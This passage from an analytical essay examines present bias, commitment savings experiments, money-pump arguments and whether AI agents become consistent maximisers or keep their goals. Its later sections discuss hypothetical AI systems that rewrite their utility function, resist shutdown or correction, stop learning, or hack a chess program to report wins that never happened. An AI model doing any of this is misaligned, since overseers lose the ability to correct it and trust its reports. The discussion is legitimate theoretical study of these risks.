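If some savers are sophisticated, they should accept an account that restricts them and offers nothing in return. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested this with a rural bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, whom they had randomly assigned to three groups. Marketers visited one group and offered them an account that they could not withdraw from, except in emergencies, until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. It paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account. A second group got a similar visit encouraging them to save but was not offered the account, and the third group got no visit.

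Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28 per cent) opened an account. Before the offer, the survey had asked everyone to choose between 200 pesos now and a larger sum in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. About 27 per cent were more impatient about the near choice than the distant one, as present bias predicts. Women who answered this way were 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account. For men the difference was about 5 points and could easily have been due to chance.

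These answers are a noisy measure of present bias, since about 20 per cent of people were inconsistent in the opposite direction. But that opposite pattern did not predict who opened an account. The link between present-biased answers and opening an account is therefore some evidence that the women's answers reflected a real conflict they were aware of.

After a year, the average balance had grown by 411 pesos more in the group offered the account than in the group with no visit, a difference equal to about 81 per cent of the average starting balance. The estimate is imprecise, and the average gain over the group that received only encouragement was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect is clearer in the share of clients who increased their savings at all, which is less sensitive to a few large savers. That share was 5.6 percentage points higher in the group offered the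 account than in the encouraged group. Even so, half of the accounts never grew beyond the opening deposit of 100 pesos. The account prevented withdrawals but did not require further deposits, so savers could still put those off.

By the end of the year, 110 accounts had matured, and the owners of 109 of them left the money in, choosing to be bound again.

Some clients may have been protecting their money from their families rather than from themselves. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that after the offer, married women with little bargaining power at home spent about 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances. Ashraf and colleagues found that married women were, if anything, less likely than single women to open an account, which is evidence against husbands being the main explanation. But they note that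 most single women there live with relatives. The account could protect a woman's savings from those relatives as well as from her own later temptation to spend.

Quitting smoking avoids that ambiguity, because only the smoker can break his own resolution to quit. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account for depositing their own money. After six months they took a urine test, and they got the money back if they passed or forfeited it to charity if they failed. Eleven per cent of the smokers accepted. Smokers who were offered the account, including those who declined it, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months.

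If the offer made no difference to those who declined it, those 3 points came from the 11 per cent who signed, and the contract led roughly a quarter of them to quit. That would be a large effect for a contract. But Hofmann notes in a World Bank blog post, *When Commitment Fails*, that 66 per cent of those who signed failed to quit and lost their savings. They knew their weakness well enough to sign but overestimated how well the contract would control it.

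In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2020) reports a similar pattern from a later experiment with 913 people on low incomes in the Philippines. She offered some of them an account with regular instalments and let them choose their own penalty for missing payments. Average savings rose substantially, but 55 per cent of those who opened the account defaulted and lost money. She suggests that they may have chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour.

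This can happen in the workshop. Suppose the agent believes in period 0 that its *β* will be 0.45 in period 1, when it will really be 0.4. It expects to produce unless something stops it, so it agrees to forfeit 3 paperclips in period 2 if it produces. It thinks this penalty is enough, because building would be worth 18 and producing 17.65. But in period 1 building is worth 16 and producing 16.8, so the agent produces, forfeits the 3 paperclips and ends up with 27. A naive agent would have refused the contract and had 30, and a fully sophisticated one would have set the penalty above 5 and had 40.

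J-PAL (2021), a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty, reviewed twelve evaluations covering twenty-one commitment savings products and concluded that no single design suits everyone. Together, the experiments show that a minority of people will pay to restrict themselves, which a maximiser with constant discounting would never do merely to control its later choices. They also suggest that most people's self-knowledge lies between Alice's and Beth's. We can't infer how common present bias is from take-up alone, because both naive people and people without the bias turn the offer down.

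### Whose values go unpursued?

Strotz describes a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". He compares these individuals to brothers who live off a family estate. The eldest controls the money, but everyone knows that each year the eldest will die and the next will take over. Each brother cares about the others, though not equally, so the one in charge may restrict how his successors can use the estate. Laibson similarly models a consumer's decisions as a game with one player for each period.

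On this view, no self in the workshop agent fails to pursue what it values. The self in period 1 prefers producing and produces. The self in period 0 preferred building, but building only became possible once a different self was in charge, and that self chose not to build. The agent in period 1 isn't akratic either, though it would be weak-willed in Holton's sense if it had resolved in period 0 to build.

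We can side with the earlier self only if we have a reason to prefer its values. One test is whether every self prefers the same outcome. In the workshop, the selves in periods 0, 2 and 3 prefer building but the self in period 1 doesn't, so the test doesn't settle which outcome is better. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider this test too strict because a single dissenting self can block a judgement that almost all the others share. They prefer to assess a life from a fictitious earlier period in which the person has nothing at stake and weighs all later periods equally. Assessed this way, building is better by 40 to 30.

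This seems a reasonable way to judge a saver's life, but none of the saver's selves takes that view. Even the self in period 0 would give up at most 4 paperclips to gain 10 later. Strotz was more cautious than O'Donoghue and Rabin, and held that respecting a person's choices has no clear meaning when his selves disagree. He suggested trusting people's decisions about their own futures in practice, as long as the dates are not too close.

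The disagreement between selves need not come from a defect. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that anyone who consistently looks ahead will care about her overall well-being in every future period, and that this makes her preferences inconsistent over time. Suppose that today she gives tomorrow's well-being a weight of 0.4 and the next day's 0.2, and that tomorrow's well-being includes 0.4 of the next day's. The pleasures of the day after tomorrow then count both directly and as part of tomorrow's well-being, with a total weight of 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.36. Today they count for nine-tenths as much as tomorrow's pleasures, but when tomorrow comes they will count for only four-tenths as much as that day's pleasures. So she will change her mind as the saver does, even though she has not undervalued the future by mistake.

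George Akerlof, as O'Donoghue and Rabin report, instead treats the long-run preferences as the person's true ones and the extra weight on the present as a kind of illusion that makes today's costs seem larger than they are. *β* is then part of the choice rule, not of the agent's values. If the agent in period 1 still judges building better by 40 to 30, but produces because the 10 immediate paperclips are so vivid, it is akratic in the same way as the dieter who feels a pull that she does not count as a reason. If the illusion also changes its judgement, the agent is mistaken about what is best. The formula fits both agents, and also a series of selves with different values.

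In the workshop with 100 periods, the naive agent never builds a tool, although all its selves would prefer building one in period 1 to never having one. The first self values building at once at 792 and never building at 406, and every later self would also be better off if the first had built. We can therefore say that something has gone wrong without choosing between the selves. Each self prefers to leave the work to the next, and wrongly believes that the next will do it. If that belief were corrected, the agent would be sophisticated and would build in period 1 with its values unchanged.

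## The exploitable trader: whether inconsistent agents become maximisers

A capable machine that lost as much as the naive agent in the long workshop might notice the loss and change itself to avoid further losses. Some writers on AI argue that machines would remove all their inconsistencies in this way and so become utility maximisers. Their argument starts from a thought experiment called the money pump.

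### Three dollars for nothing

Suppose a trader owns A. She prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and would pay a dollar for each swap. A dealer gives her B for A and a dollar, then C for B and a dollar, then A for C and a dollar. She has A again and is 3 dollars poorer. If she started with 100 dollars, the dealer can repeat the cycle 33 times and leave her with one dollar. No utility function represents her preferences, because it would have to assign B a higher number than A, C a higher number than B, and A a higher number than C.

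A trader with circular preferences can lose even without a dealer to exploit her. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. He drives in circles, using up time and energy, and never improves his situation by his own standards.

Looking ahead can protect the trader. Suppose she knows that the dealer will make the three offers in order and leave as soon as she refuses one. She can see that if she accepts C, she will then pay for A and end up with A and 3 dollars less. She would rather stop at B, having paid only 1 dollar, so she makes the first swap and refuses the second. Defenders of the axioms have designed more elaborate pumps to exploit traders who know every offer in advance, but these need further assumptions about how she chooses.

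Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the argument about AI, which he traces to Omohundro and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It has two main premises. The first is that any agent that breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms will accept some series of trades that guarantees a loss. The second is that advanced AI systems will not be exploitable in this way, because developers will work hard to make them competent, keep the ones that perform best, and use AI to improve them further. If both premises are true, these systems will satisfy the axioms and behave as if they maximised expected utility. Bales adds a third premise, that knowing this would help us predict what they do, and rejects all three.

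### The trader who cannot compare

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the mathematics behind the first premise. Writers on AI often cite theorems that supposedly show that an agent who is not a maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. Other results do, but they are about something else. Dutch book arguments, for example, show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. These arguments don't restrict her preferences.

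Critics reply that every theorem has assumptions and that a plain English summary usually leaves some out. They are right that part of this dispute is about what to call a theorem. But completeness, the axiom that the agent can compare any two options, is an important assumption. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives the most extensive set of money-pump arguments, arguing for completeness first and then relying on it to argue for the other three axioms.

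A trader owns a boat (A) and could swap it for a violin (B). She doesn't prefer either, but she isn't indifferent between them. If she were, adding a dollar to the boat would make her prefer it, yet she still has no preference after a dollar is added or the hull is slightly scratched. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the more serious example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. It also cites experiments in which people had incomplete preferences.

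A utility function cannot represent a gap. If it gave the boat and the violin different numbers, she would prefer the one with the higher number, so their numbers would have to be equal. She also has no preference between the scratched boat (A−) and the violin, so those numbers would have to be equal too. Both boats would then have the same number, even though she prefers the intact one.

The dealer can pump this trader in two steps. He offers her the violin for the boat, and since she doesn't prefer the boat, she may accept. He then offers her the scratched boat for the violin, and she may accept that too. She now has a scratched boat when she could have kept an intact one. Unlike the trader with circular preferences, she had no preference for either swap and could have refused both.

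Thornley points out that she can avoid the loss by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. When she took the violin, she turned down the intact boat. The scratched boat is worse than the intact one, so she keeps the violin.

If she knows what offers are coming, the rule never makes her act against her preferences. Suppose it did. She has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. The rule excludes X because it is worse than A, but Y is worse still. She would have foreseen that both options were worse than A and kept A.

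Gustafsson objects that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get. By the time the dealer offers the scratched boat, the trader can no longer get the intact one and has no preference between her two remaining options, so the boat she gave up should not affect her choice. Thornley answers that he is predicting how advanced machines will choose, not saying what rationality requires, and that a machine that remembers its past choices could easily follow the rule. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further and takes the success of such rules as a reason to doubt Gustafsson's principle.

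Thornley's argument in this exchange is the stronger one for prediction. Following the rule leaves the trader no worse off by her own standards, and it prevents a loss she would regret.

The rule makes her look more like a maximiser over time. Once she has turned down the boat, she treats the violin as better than the scratched boat, and each further option she turns down may close another gap. But how the gaps close depends on the order of the dealer's offers, and she may never turn down enough options to complete her ranking. An observer who assumed that her preferences were stable could still detect a gap. If she freely swapped the boat for the violin and then refused to swap back for the boat and a dollar, she could not have been indifferent between the boat and the violin. Bales suspects that a money-pump argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model behaviour, but he leaves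 the question open and bases his case on other grounds.

### How much protection is worth

Bales's objection to the first premise concerns the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but will not exchange B for a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. This agent violates continuity. It would pay a penny to remove a risk of C, whether that risk was 10 per cent, 1 per cent or one in a billion. It gets something it values for its penny, so it has not accepted a guaranteed loss, though its choice may look foolish. Bales imagines a machine that gives infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. The machine might pay a penny to remove any risk of that suffering and not consider this a mistake.

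Against the second premise, he argues that protection from money pumps is less valuable than it appears. An exploitable preference does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to take advantage of it and is able to. If a machine has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. Consistent preferences also don't protect an agent from fraud, threats or trades with better-informed investors, and a swindler whose money pump fails can try one of these instead.

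Successful organisations tolerate inconsistencies of this kind. Suppose a company's board has three members who vote on plans X, Y and Z. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z and two prefer Z to X, so the board has circular preferences although none of its members does. Many boards decide by majority vote despite strong competition between companies, presumably because nobody exploits the circular preferences or because the advantages of voting outweigh the harm they cause.

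Full consistency also has drawbacks. Teaching a machine about financial markets might protect it from more losses than spending the same effort on making its preferences consistent. The computation can also be very hard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who prefers road networks on which a salesman can visit every town for less than a certain sum. The preference makes sense, but checking whether a large network satisfies it can take an enormous amount of computation. For many utility functions, an agent with limited time must either approximate the best choice or obey the axioms while giving up on its original values.

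Bales thinks the disadvantages of complete protection probably outweigh the benefits. Nobody has measured either, so this is a judgement about plausibility, and it could be wrong for a machine whose rivals could read its source code. He allows that an advanced AI might resemble a maximiser in the situations it meets most often, or where people are most likely to exploit it.

We can measure in money how closely an agent resembles a maximiser. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) uses a consumer's purchases at different prices to measure how much a perfectly shrewd dealer could extract from her. Suppose she buys five loaves when bread costs 3 dollars and only two when it costs 1. A dealer who bought three loaves on the cheap day and sold them to her on the expensive day would make 6 dollars. The larger this profit, the further she is from maximising the value of her bread minus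 what she pays for it. But if she needed more bread on the expensive day because she had guests, she may not have made a mistake.

Bales raises the same difficulty for the third premise. As Shah showed with the twitching robot, for any behaviour there is a utility function that fits it, so even the trader who pays 3 dollars to get A back might be a maximiser who likes variety. Knowing that a machine will be a maximiser is therefore informative only if we already know roughly what it values. Bales suggests that studying which goals AI systems are likely to have may then be more informative than expected utility theory.

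### The incentive to become consistent

Omohundro expects most of the pressure towards consistency to come from the machine itself. He says competitors and natural selection can act only on weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for all possible weaknesses, and would have an incentive to remove them "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". The benefits of a better algorithm would also last as long as the machine did. He concludes that such systems will approach the rational agent of economic theory.

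He later gave more weight to the condition about resources. *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), a set of slides on his website, states that full rationality requires too many resources. It describes a rational designer who chooses the best mind that fits within limits on space and time. Some of the minds it considers are very simple, and the simplest always takes the same action. A simple mind can be the best one within those limits without being a maximiser.

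Omohundro also considers making a machine feel sick at the thought of changing its own code. He thinks this would fail because the machine would treat the revulsion as one more obstacle. It might build another machine to do the calculations it cannot bring itself to do. A maximiser would do this if the revulsion were not part of its values. But if the revulsion works on the machine as the cake works on the dieter, the machine could judge that building the second machine was best and still not build it. Omohundro assumes that a machine will act on its reasons for self-improvement, but we need to find out whether it will.

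As evidence from people, he points out that Americans and others spend heavily on self-improvement, an industry he put at 8 billion dollars a year. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI prediction case study 5*, which examines his forecast, one participant replies that many people do not want to improve themselves in his sense, and that this should count against him. Another answers that they may be maximising utility under constraints that an AI would not face. Neither considers people who want to improve but don't, who presumably buy many self-improvement books.

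Grace makes a weaker claim than Omohundro. She argues that coherence arguments create incentives, and that incentives make some behaviour more likely even if they rule nothing out. An incoherent agent has an incentive to reform itself, its makers have an incentive to make it more coherent, and coherent agents may have a competitive advantage over it.

Her example is Assistant-Bot, which buys you a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It then pays 2 dollars more for a version that adds morning classes, and accepts a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay 6 dollars a week and can't attend the classes. If the bot has internal preferences for better memberships and for saving you money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change. This is true even if an observer could explain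 its behaviour another way, such as by supposing that it enjoys talking to the gym's sales staff.

Grace also expects reform to make agents more goal-directed. Suppose a machine accepts any price between 10 and 15 blue balls for a red one, whether it is buying or selling. A dealer could repeatedly sell it a red ball for 15 and buy it back for 10. She thinks the machine is more likely to settle on a price of about 12 than to come to prefer a particular sequence of trades, as Shah's robot might. It would then want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them. As she says, this is a guess about how reform usually goes, but it is a reasonable one for a machine that started out wanting ordinary things like money.

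She does not claim that the pressure is strong. People have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and still reliably break the independence axiom in some well-known choices between gambles. Competition may not do much to make them coherent either, since *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites arguments that competitive markets can protect people whose preferences break the axioms.

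According to AI Impacts, an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, it can change its own preferences, the likely loss is large enough to make the problem a priority, and the prospect of loss motivates it to change. That prospect may not motivate the trader with circular preferences, who might look back at her three swaps, note that each was an improvement, and conclude that losing 3 dollars must be good.

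### Repair as one more thing to pursue

In the cases so far, the fault has been in the preferences. The man with the tax return may have consistent preferences but a choice rule that doesn't follow them. A money pump isn't designed to detect this fault, though he loses by it, and a dealer can sometimes profit from a similar one. In the three-period workshop, the agent with a present bias would pay up to 4 paperclips for the lock and later up to 2 for the key. If a locksmith charged 3 for the lock, then came back unexpectedly and charged 1 for the key, the agent would produce just as it would have without the lock, but end up 4 paperclips poorer.

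An exploitable agent has a reason to repair its inconsistencies, but repair is a means like any other. The benefit may not justify the effort, and even when it does, the agent may never carry out the repair.

Suppose the naive agent in the workshop with 100 periods could remove its present bias by spending one period on a repair, during which it makes nothing. It would build the tool in the next period and make 20 paperclips in each of the remaining 98, for a total of 1,960 instead of the 1,000 it would make without the repair. But the agent gains and loses exactly as much by delaying the repair one period as by delaying the tool, so it always plans to repair itself in the next period and never does.

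A sophisticated agent foresees this and might give something up to bind itself, as a minority of people do when a bank offers them a restrictive account. It also has to act in time, because an agent with a present bias wants its later selves to be patient but does not want to become patient immediately. In period 0 of the three-period workshop, removing the bias would be worth 4 paperclips to the agent, because it would then build. In period 1 the agent would refuse the same repair even if it were free, since it now prefers producing and the repair would make it build.

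Omohundro warns that repair can also go wrong, because a change that subtly altered a system's goals could make it act badly, by its present standards, for its whole future. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many AI systems would decline to make themselves more capable for this reason. Like people building AI, they would have to find a way to make a more powerful system keep their goals. Copying the goal may not be enough. If a machine gets credit only for paperclips it makes itself, a successor with the same rule will get credit only for its own, and the two will compete for steel.

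How much this danger matters depends on how much the agent would gain from the repair. The naive agent expects 1,000 paperclips without repair and 1,960 with it. If a failed repair would leave it making none, attempting the repair still raises the expected number of paperclips as long as the chance of failure is below about 49 per cent. A repair that would add only 30 paperclips to the 1,000 is not worth a 3 per cent risk. Salib's argument is therefore stronger for an agent that is already close to maximising, and so has little left to gain, than for one that pursues its goals very badly. Removing a small bias is also a smaller change than the increases in capability that Salib has in mind, so it may carry less risk.

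An agent may object to having its preferences made consistent, even if the change goes as planned. The trader with circular preferences must give up at least one of them to become consistent. Suppose she drops her preference for A over C and still prefers C to B and B to A. She will then prefer C to A, and will pay a dollar to exchange A for C. By her current preferences, she would be paying for something worse. Bales notes that the same problem arises for a machine designing a successor, at least if the machine cares about outcomes and not about who brings them about. Whichever preference it removes, the successor may spend resources on something the machine doesn't want. Grace also leaves open whether a truly incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform.

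An akratic agent's fault may lie in her judgement or in her failure to act on it. If someone had strengthened Emily's will while she was on her chemistry course, she would have acted on a mistaken judgement and finished a PhD that did not suit her. The dieter has less reason to hesitate over such a repair, because she has considered what the cake offers and still thinks the salad better. But if *v* measures real discomfort at resisting the cake, and not just a pull towards it, a repair that only made her ignore the discomfort would leave her uncomfortable every day.

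Someone else can repair the agent. If Assistant-Bot wastes its owner's money, the owner has a reason to fix it, and can do so even if the bot's weak will keeps it from fixing itself. This seems the most dependable of Grace's three routes for a weak-willed agent. But the owner will want the bot to pursue the owner's goals, and may be content to leave it weak in pursuing anything else.

A weak-willed machine may have to remove its weakness only once, whereas a dieter has to resist cake every day. If the machine has a 1 per cent chance of going through with the repair in any period, independently of the others, the chance that it has done so is 63 per cent after 100 periods and over 99 per cent after 500. Given enough time and the ability to rewrite itself, an agent that usually fails to act on its judgement could therefore become one that always does. This does not apply to the naive agent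 in the workshop, which has no chance of repairing itself in any period because it never does what it had planned.

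## The painter who drops her goal: whether having a goal is a reason to keep it

A machine that can rewrite its choice rule can probably rewrite its goals too. Omohundro and Bostrom expect it to keep its goals, because an agent that stops wanting paperclips will probably make fewer. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that this requires a rational agent to keep its goals.

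In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She spends that day painting, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no interest in the wall, which stays half blue.

### No moment of failure

On the first day, Marian has the goal and does that day's painting. On the second, she doesn't paint the wall, but she no longer has a goal that painting would serve. She never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time. Southan and his co-authors conclude that dropping the goal was not instrumentally irrational. Their critics accept these facts but reject the conclusion.

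They conclude only that Marian may drop her goal. They accept that she could also rationally have pressed the button, and they don't predict that machines will discard their goals. Of the three claims within instrumental convergence, they accept that keeping a goal is useful, since it usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but deny that an agent would be irrational to drop it. If they are right, we can't conclude that an agent will press the button just because it is rational.

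The argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Means-rationality is adopting suitable means to an end, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality. Ends-rationality is choosing one's ends for reasons. If Marian had promised a neighbour a blue wall, or would be happier with one, she would have a reason to keep the goal that did not depend on her already having it.

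Bostrom cannot rely on reasons of that kind. He combines instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have more or less any final goal. He wants to predict the behaviour of machines whose goals nobody knows, and such a machine might not care about promises or have any well-being to protect. Ends-rationality can also lead an agent to give up a goal, as when someone who values consistency for its own sake thinks it over and decides that it doesn't matter.

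Even if Marian makes no mistake at any moment, her two days as a whole might still be irrational. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A saver loses almost nothing by skipping any one deposit, but if she skips them all, she has pursued her goal badly. Marian likewise spent a day producing half a blue wall, which is no use to anyone. The comparison is imperfect because the saver wants her savings throughout, while Marian wants the blue wall for only one of the two days.

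### The delay objection

Most critics say that Marian makes a mistake when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it won't be unless she keeps the goal. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to achieving it, and she chooses not to keep it.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to give up means one will need later. If Marian pressed the button and then poured away the paint, she would wake up wanting a blue wall but unable to paint it. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. By the time it is clear that the wall won't be finished, finishing it is no longer her goal, so she never fails at a goal she still has.

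Critics reply that Marian is means-irrational on the first day because she has the goal then and doesn't take the necessary means to it. On their view, means-rationality doesn't depend on whether the goal is achieved, since rain could stop Marian even if she did everything right, and a stranger could finish the wall even if she did everything wrong.

This reply seems right, and the exception is also hard to confine to cases like Marian's. Suppose a father wants his children to have his house after he dies and knows they will get it only if he signs a will, but he never signs one. When the house goes to someone else, he no longer has any goals, so he too never fails to achieve a goal he still has. Yet he was surely irrational not to sign. To treat Marian differently, one would have to explain why giving up a goal differs from losing it by dying, since in both cases the failure comes after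 the goal has gone.

One possible explanation comes from a dispute about what having a goal requires. On the narrow-scope view, anyone who has a goal must take the necessary means to it. On the wide-scope view, she must either take the means or drop the goal. The father never does either. Marian drops her goal, but not until that night, so for the rest of the first day she has the goal and refuses the means. The wide-scope view would excuse her more clearly if she could give up the goal as soon as she decided against the button.

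It would also excuse much more than dropping goals. A machine that wanted paperclips but found steel hard to get could comply by ceasing to want paperclips. An agent that could change its goals at will would then never be rationally required to pursue any means, whether steel, money or survival.

Another objection is that a goal Marian is willing to lose was never really her goal. If an employee says her goal is to finish a report but has no desire to finish it, her boss may doubt that she has the goal. On this view, having a goal includes being disposed to make the choices that would achieve it, and someone with that disposition would press the button. But by the same reasoning, the man with the tax return never really wanted to file it. Anyone who thinks akrasia is possible should allow that Marian might want a blue wall and still not press the button.

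### Two ways to value the future

Whether Marian should press the button depends on how she values a future in which her goals have changed. Let *s*<sub>t</sub> be the state of the world at time *t*, *V*<sub>t</sub> the values the agent has at that time, and *V*<sub>0</sub> its present values. One kind of agent judges the whole future by its present values, and so maximises

Σ<sub>t</sub> *V*<sub>0</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>)

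Another judges each period by the values it will have in that period, and maximises

Σ<sub>t</sub> *V*<sub>t</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>)

These sums are equal as long as the agent's values stay the same. Suppose the workshop agent has built its tool, has two periods left, and can rewrite its goal before the first of them begins. The tool can make 20 paperclips or 25 staples per period.

| Goal after the rewrite | What happens in the two periods | Worth by present values | Worth by later values |
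|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 40 paperclips | 40 | 40 |
| Staples | 50 staples | 0 | 50 |
| None: it rates every period at 100 | Nothing in particular | 0 | 200 |

An agent of the first kind keeps its goal, while an agent of the second kind switches to staples if that is the only alternative. If it can, the second agent instead adopts values that anything would satisfy.

The last column assumes that we can compare a unit of the staple agent's utility with a unit of the paperclip agent's. The unit is arbitrary, so we could double all the numbers for paperclips and make the second agent prefer keeping its goal to switching to staples. To predict what an agent of this kind will do, we therefore need a common scale for all the values it might come to have. We don't need one for an agent of the first kind, because it uses only one utility function.

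Marian does not fit the second formula well either, since she isn't looking for an easier goal. Southan and his co-authors say that dropping a goal need not satisfy anything. They claim only that it leaves nothing unsatisfied. Ronya, for example, has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers her some. She drops the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. Judged by the goal she had on Monday, she fails once. If we count only failures to achieve a goal she has at the time, she never fails, and she wouldn't have failed if she had kept the goal and eaten the cake. By this count the two options tie, so she may choose either.

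The tie disappears once success is uncertain. Suppose Marian presses the button, but there is a one-in-five chance that rain will stop her finishing the wall. The expected number of failures is then 0.2 if she keeps the goal and zero if she drops it. An agent that cared only about avoiding such failures would drop every goal it might not achieve. Southan and his co-authors don't claim that Marian minimises anything, so this is not an objection to what they say about her. But to predict what a machine will do, we need to know how it compares futures in which its goals differ, and the definition of means-rationality doesn't specify this.

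People seem to have goals of both kinds. A novelist may want her book to be published even if she later stops caring about it. Someone who wants to play tennis on Saturday usually doesn't mind missing the game if she no longer feels like playing by then. The delay objection is correct about goals like the novelist's, and the timing argument is most plausible for goals like the tennis player's.

Critics expect machines to have the novelist's kind of goal, because people often do and because nobody has a good plan for building very useful machines without such goals. They may well be right, but this is a prediction about what engineers will build, and Bostrom's thesis was supposed to cover superintelligent machines quite unlike any we know.

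### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, work out mathematically which agents keep their goals. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an act and its next utility function. Every function scores each step on the same scale from 0 to 1, and the agent discounts later steps at a constant rate *γ*. Everitt and colleagues let the agent make any change at any time, deliberately overstating what a real machine could do.

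They compare agents that differ in how they evaluate a change.

| Agent | Scores the future by | Predicts its later acts from | Effect on its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present or its changed plan | Replaces it with one that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present plan, even after a change | May lose it by accident |
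| Realistic | Its present utility function | The plan it will have after the change | Keeps it, apart from harmless changes |

In one example, a machine plays chess by typing its moves and gets rewards for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1.

A hedonistic machine types the command. Its total score is then 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + …, or 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 if *γ* is 0.9. No future can score higher, so it has no further reason to play well. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and may be hard for people to stop. Alternatively, it might not care whether anyone switches it off.

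An ignorant machine predicts that it will go on playing as it does now whether or not it types the command. Both options look equally good to it, so it may type the command, and it may damage its own code for the same reason. This machine values winning and always takes an option it ranks highest, yet it can stop pursuing wins because it does not understand that its future choices depend on its code.

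A realistic machine foresees that its altered self would not try to win. That outcome scores lower on its present utility function, so it leaves the command alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such a machine starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will choose acts that are optimal by the original function. It may still rewrite itself in ways that don't affect this, for example to run faster.

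Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier result of this kind. Hibbard shows that an agent will leave its utility function alone if it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and his co-authors drop this condition. They point out that Hibbard's result would hold for ignorant agents too, because an agent that sees no difference between changing and staying as it is will be safe if it always breaks ties in favour of staying.

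They admit that the realistic agent's success is nearly a tautology, since they measure performance by the original utility function, which the agent maximises. The result is still useful because it shows that Omohundro's argument for goal preservation assumes an agent that foresees how a change would affect its behaviour and judges the result by its present values. Marian does foresee the change, so if she also judges the second day by her present values, she presses the button.

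An agent that keeps its goal may still not pursue what its designers had in mind. A realistic machine may hack the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. The machine has still kept its goal, which was always to get rewards. It will also resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong goal. If they meant it to learn its goal gradually, it may rewrite itself to stop learning.

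### When changing a goal serves it

Even an agent that judges the whole future by its present values sometimes has reason to change them. Gallow describes a case in which Sia repeatedly chooses between two buttons. At first, her only goal is to press the left one as many times as possible. Each press gives her the goal of pressing the other button as many times as possible.

Suppose she has three presses. If she presses right each time, she keeps her goal throughout but achieves none of it. If she presses right once, she can get at most one left press from the remaining two. If she starts by pressing left, she will then want to press right, but doing so restores her original goal and she can finish with another left press. That makes two left presses, the most she can get, so she best achieves her original goal by changing it at the start.

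This does not contradict the theorem about realistic agents. In that model, an agent can combine any act with any utility function, so it never has to give up its goal to act on it, whereas Sia cannot press left and keep her goal. The model also assumes that the rest of the world does not respond to changes in the agent's values, which excludes Bostrom's example of a supplier who deals only with agents that value keeping promises. Gallow regards cases like Sia's as exceptions, and he finds that agents with randomly chosen desires are still somewhat biased towards keeping those desires.

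*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that survival can help an agent with several goals to achieve one of them without helping it to achieve its goals as a whole. The same is true of keeping a goal. This rarely matters for a perfect maximiser, because it already gives each goal its proper weight and would distort its choices by dropping one. A weak-willed agent may have more to gain from dropping a goal. When the cake's temptation is 5, lunch is worth 6 to the dieter, but it would be worth 10 if she could press a button to lose her craving. If the craving is one of her desires, she has a good reason to want to lose it.

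### Losing a goal and failing to act on it

Suppose Marian's brother Tom has half-painted a wall of his own. He pressed his button, so on the second morning he still wants a blue wall. He judges that painting is the best thing he could do today, but he sits in the garden instead. Marian, who didn't press hers and no longer wants a blue wall, sits beside him. Both walls stay half blue, but only Tom is failing to pursue something he values. If a neighbour offers to finish both walls for free, Tom will probably accept with relief, while Marian won't mind either way. A stronger will would get Tom back to work, but not Marian.

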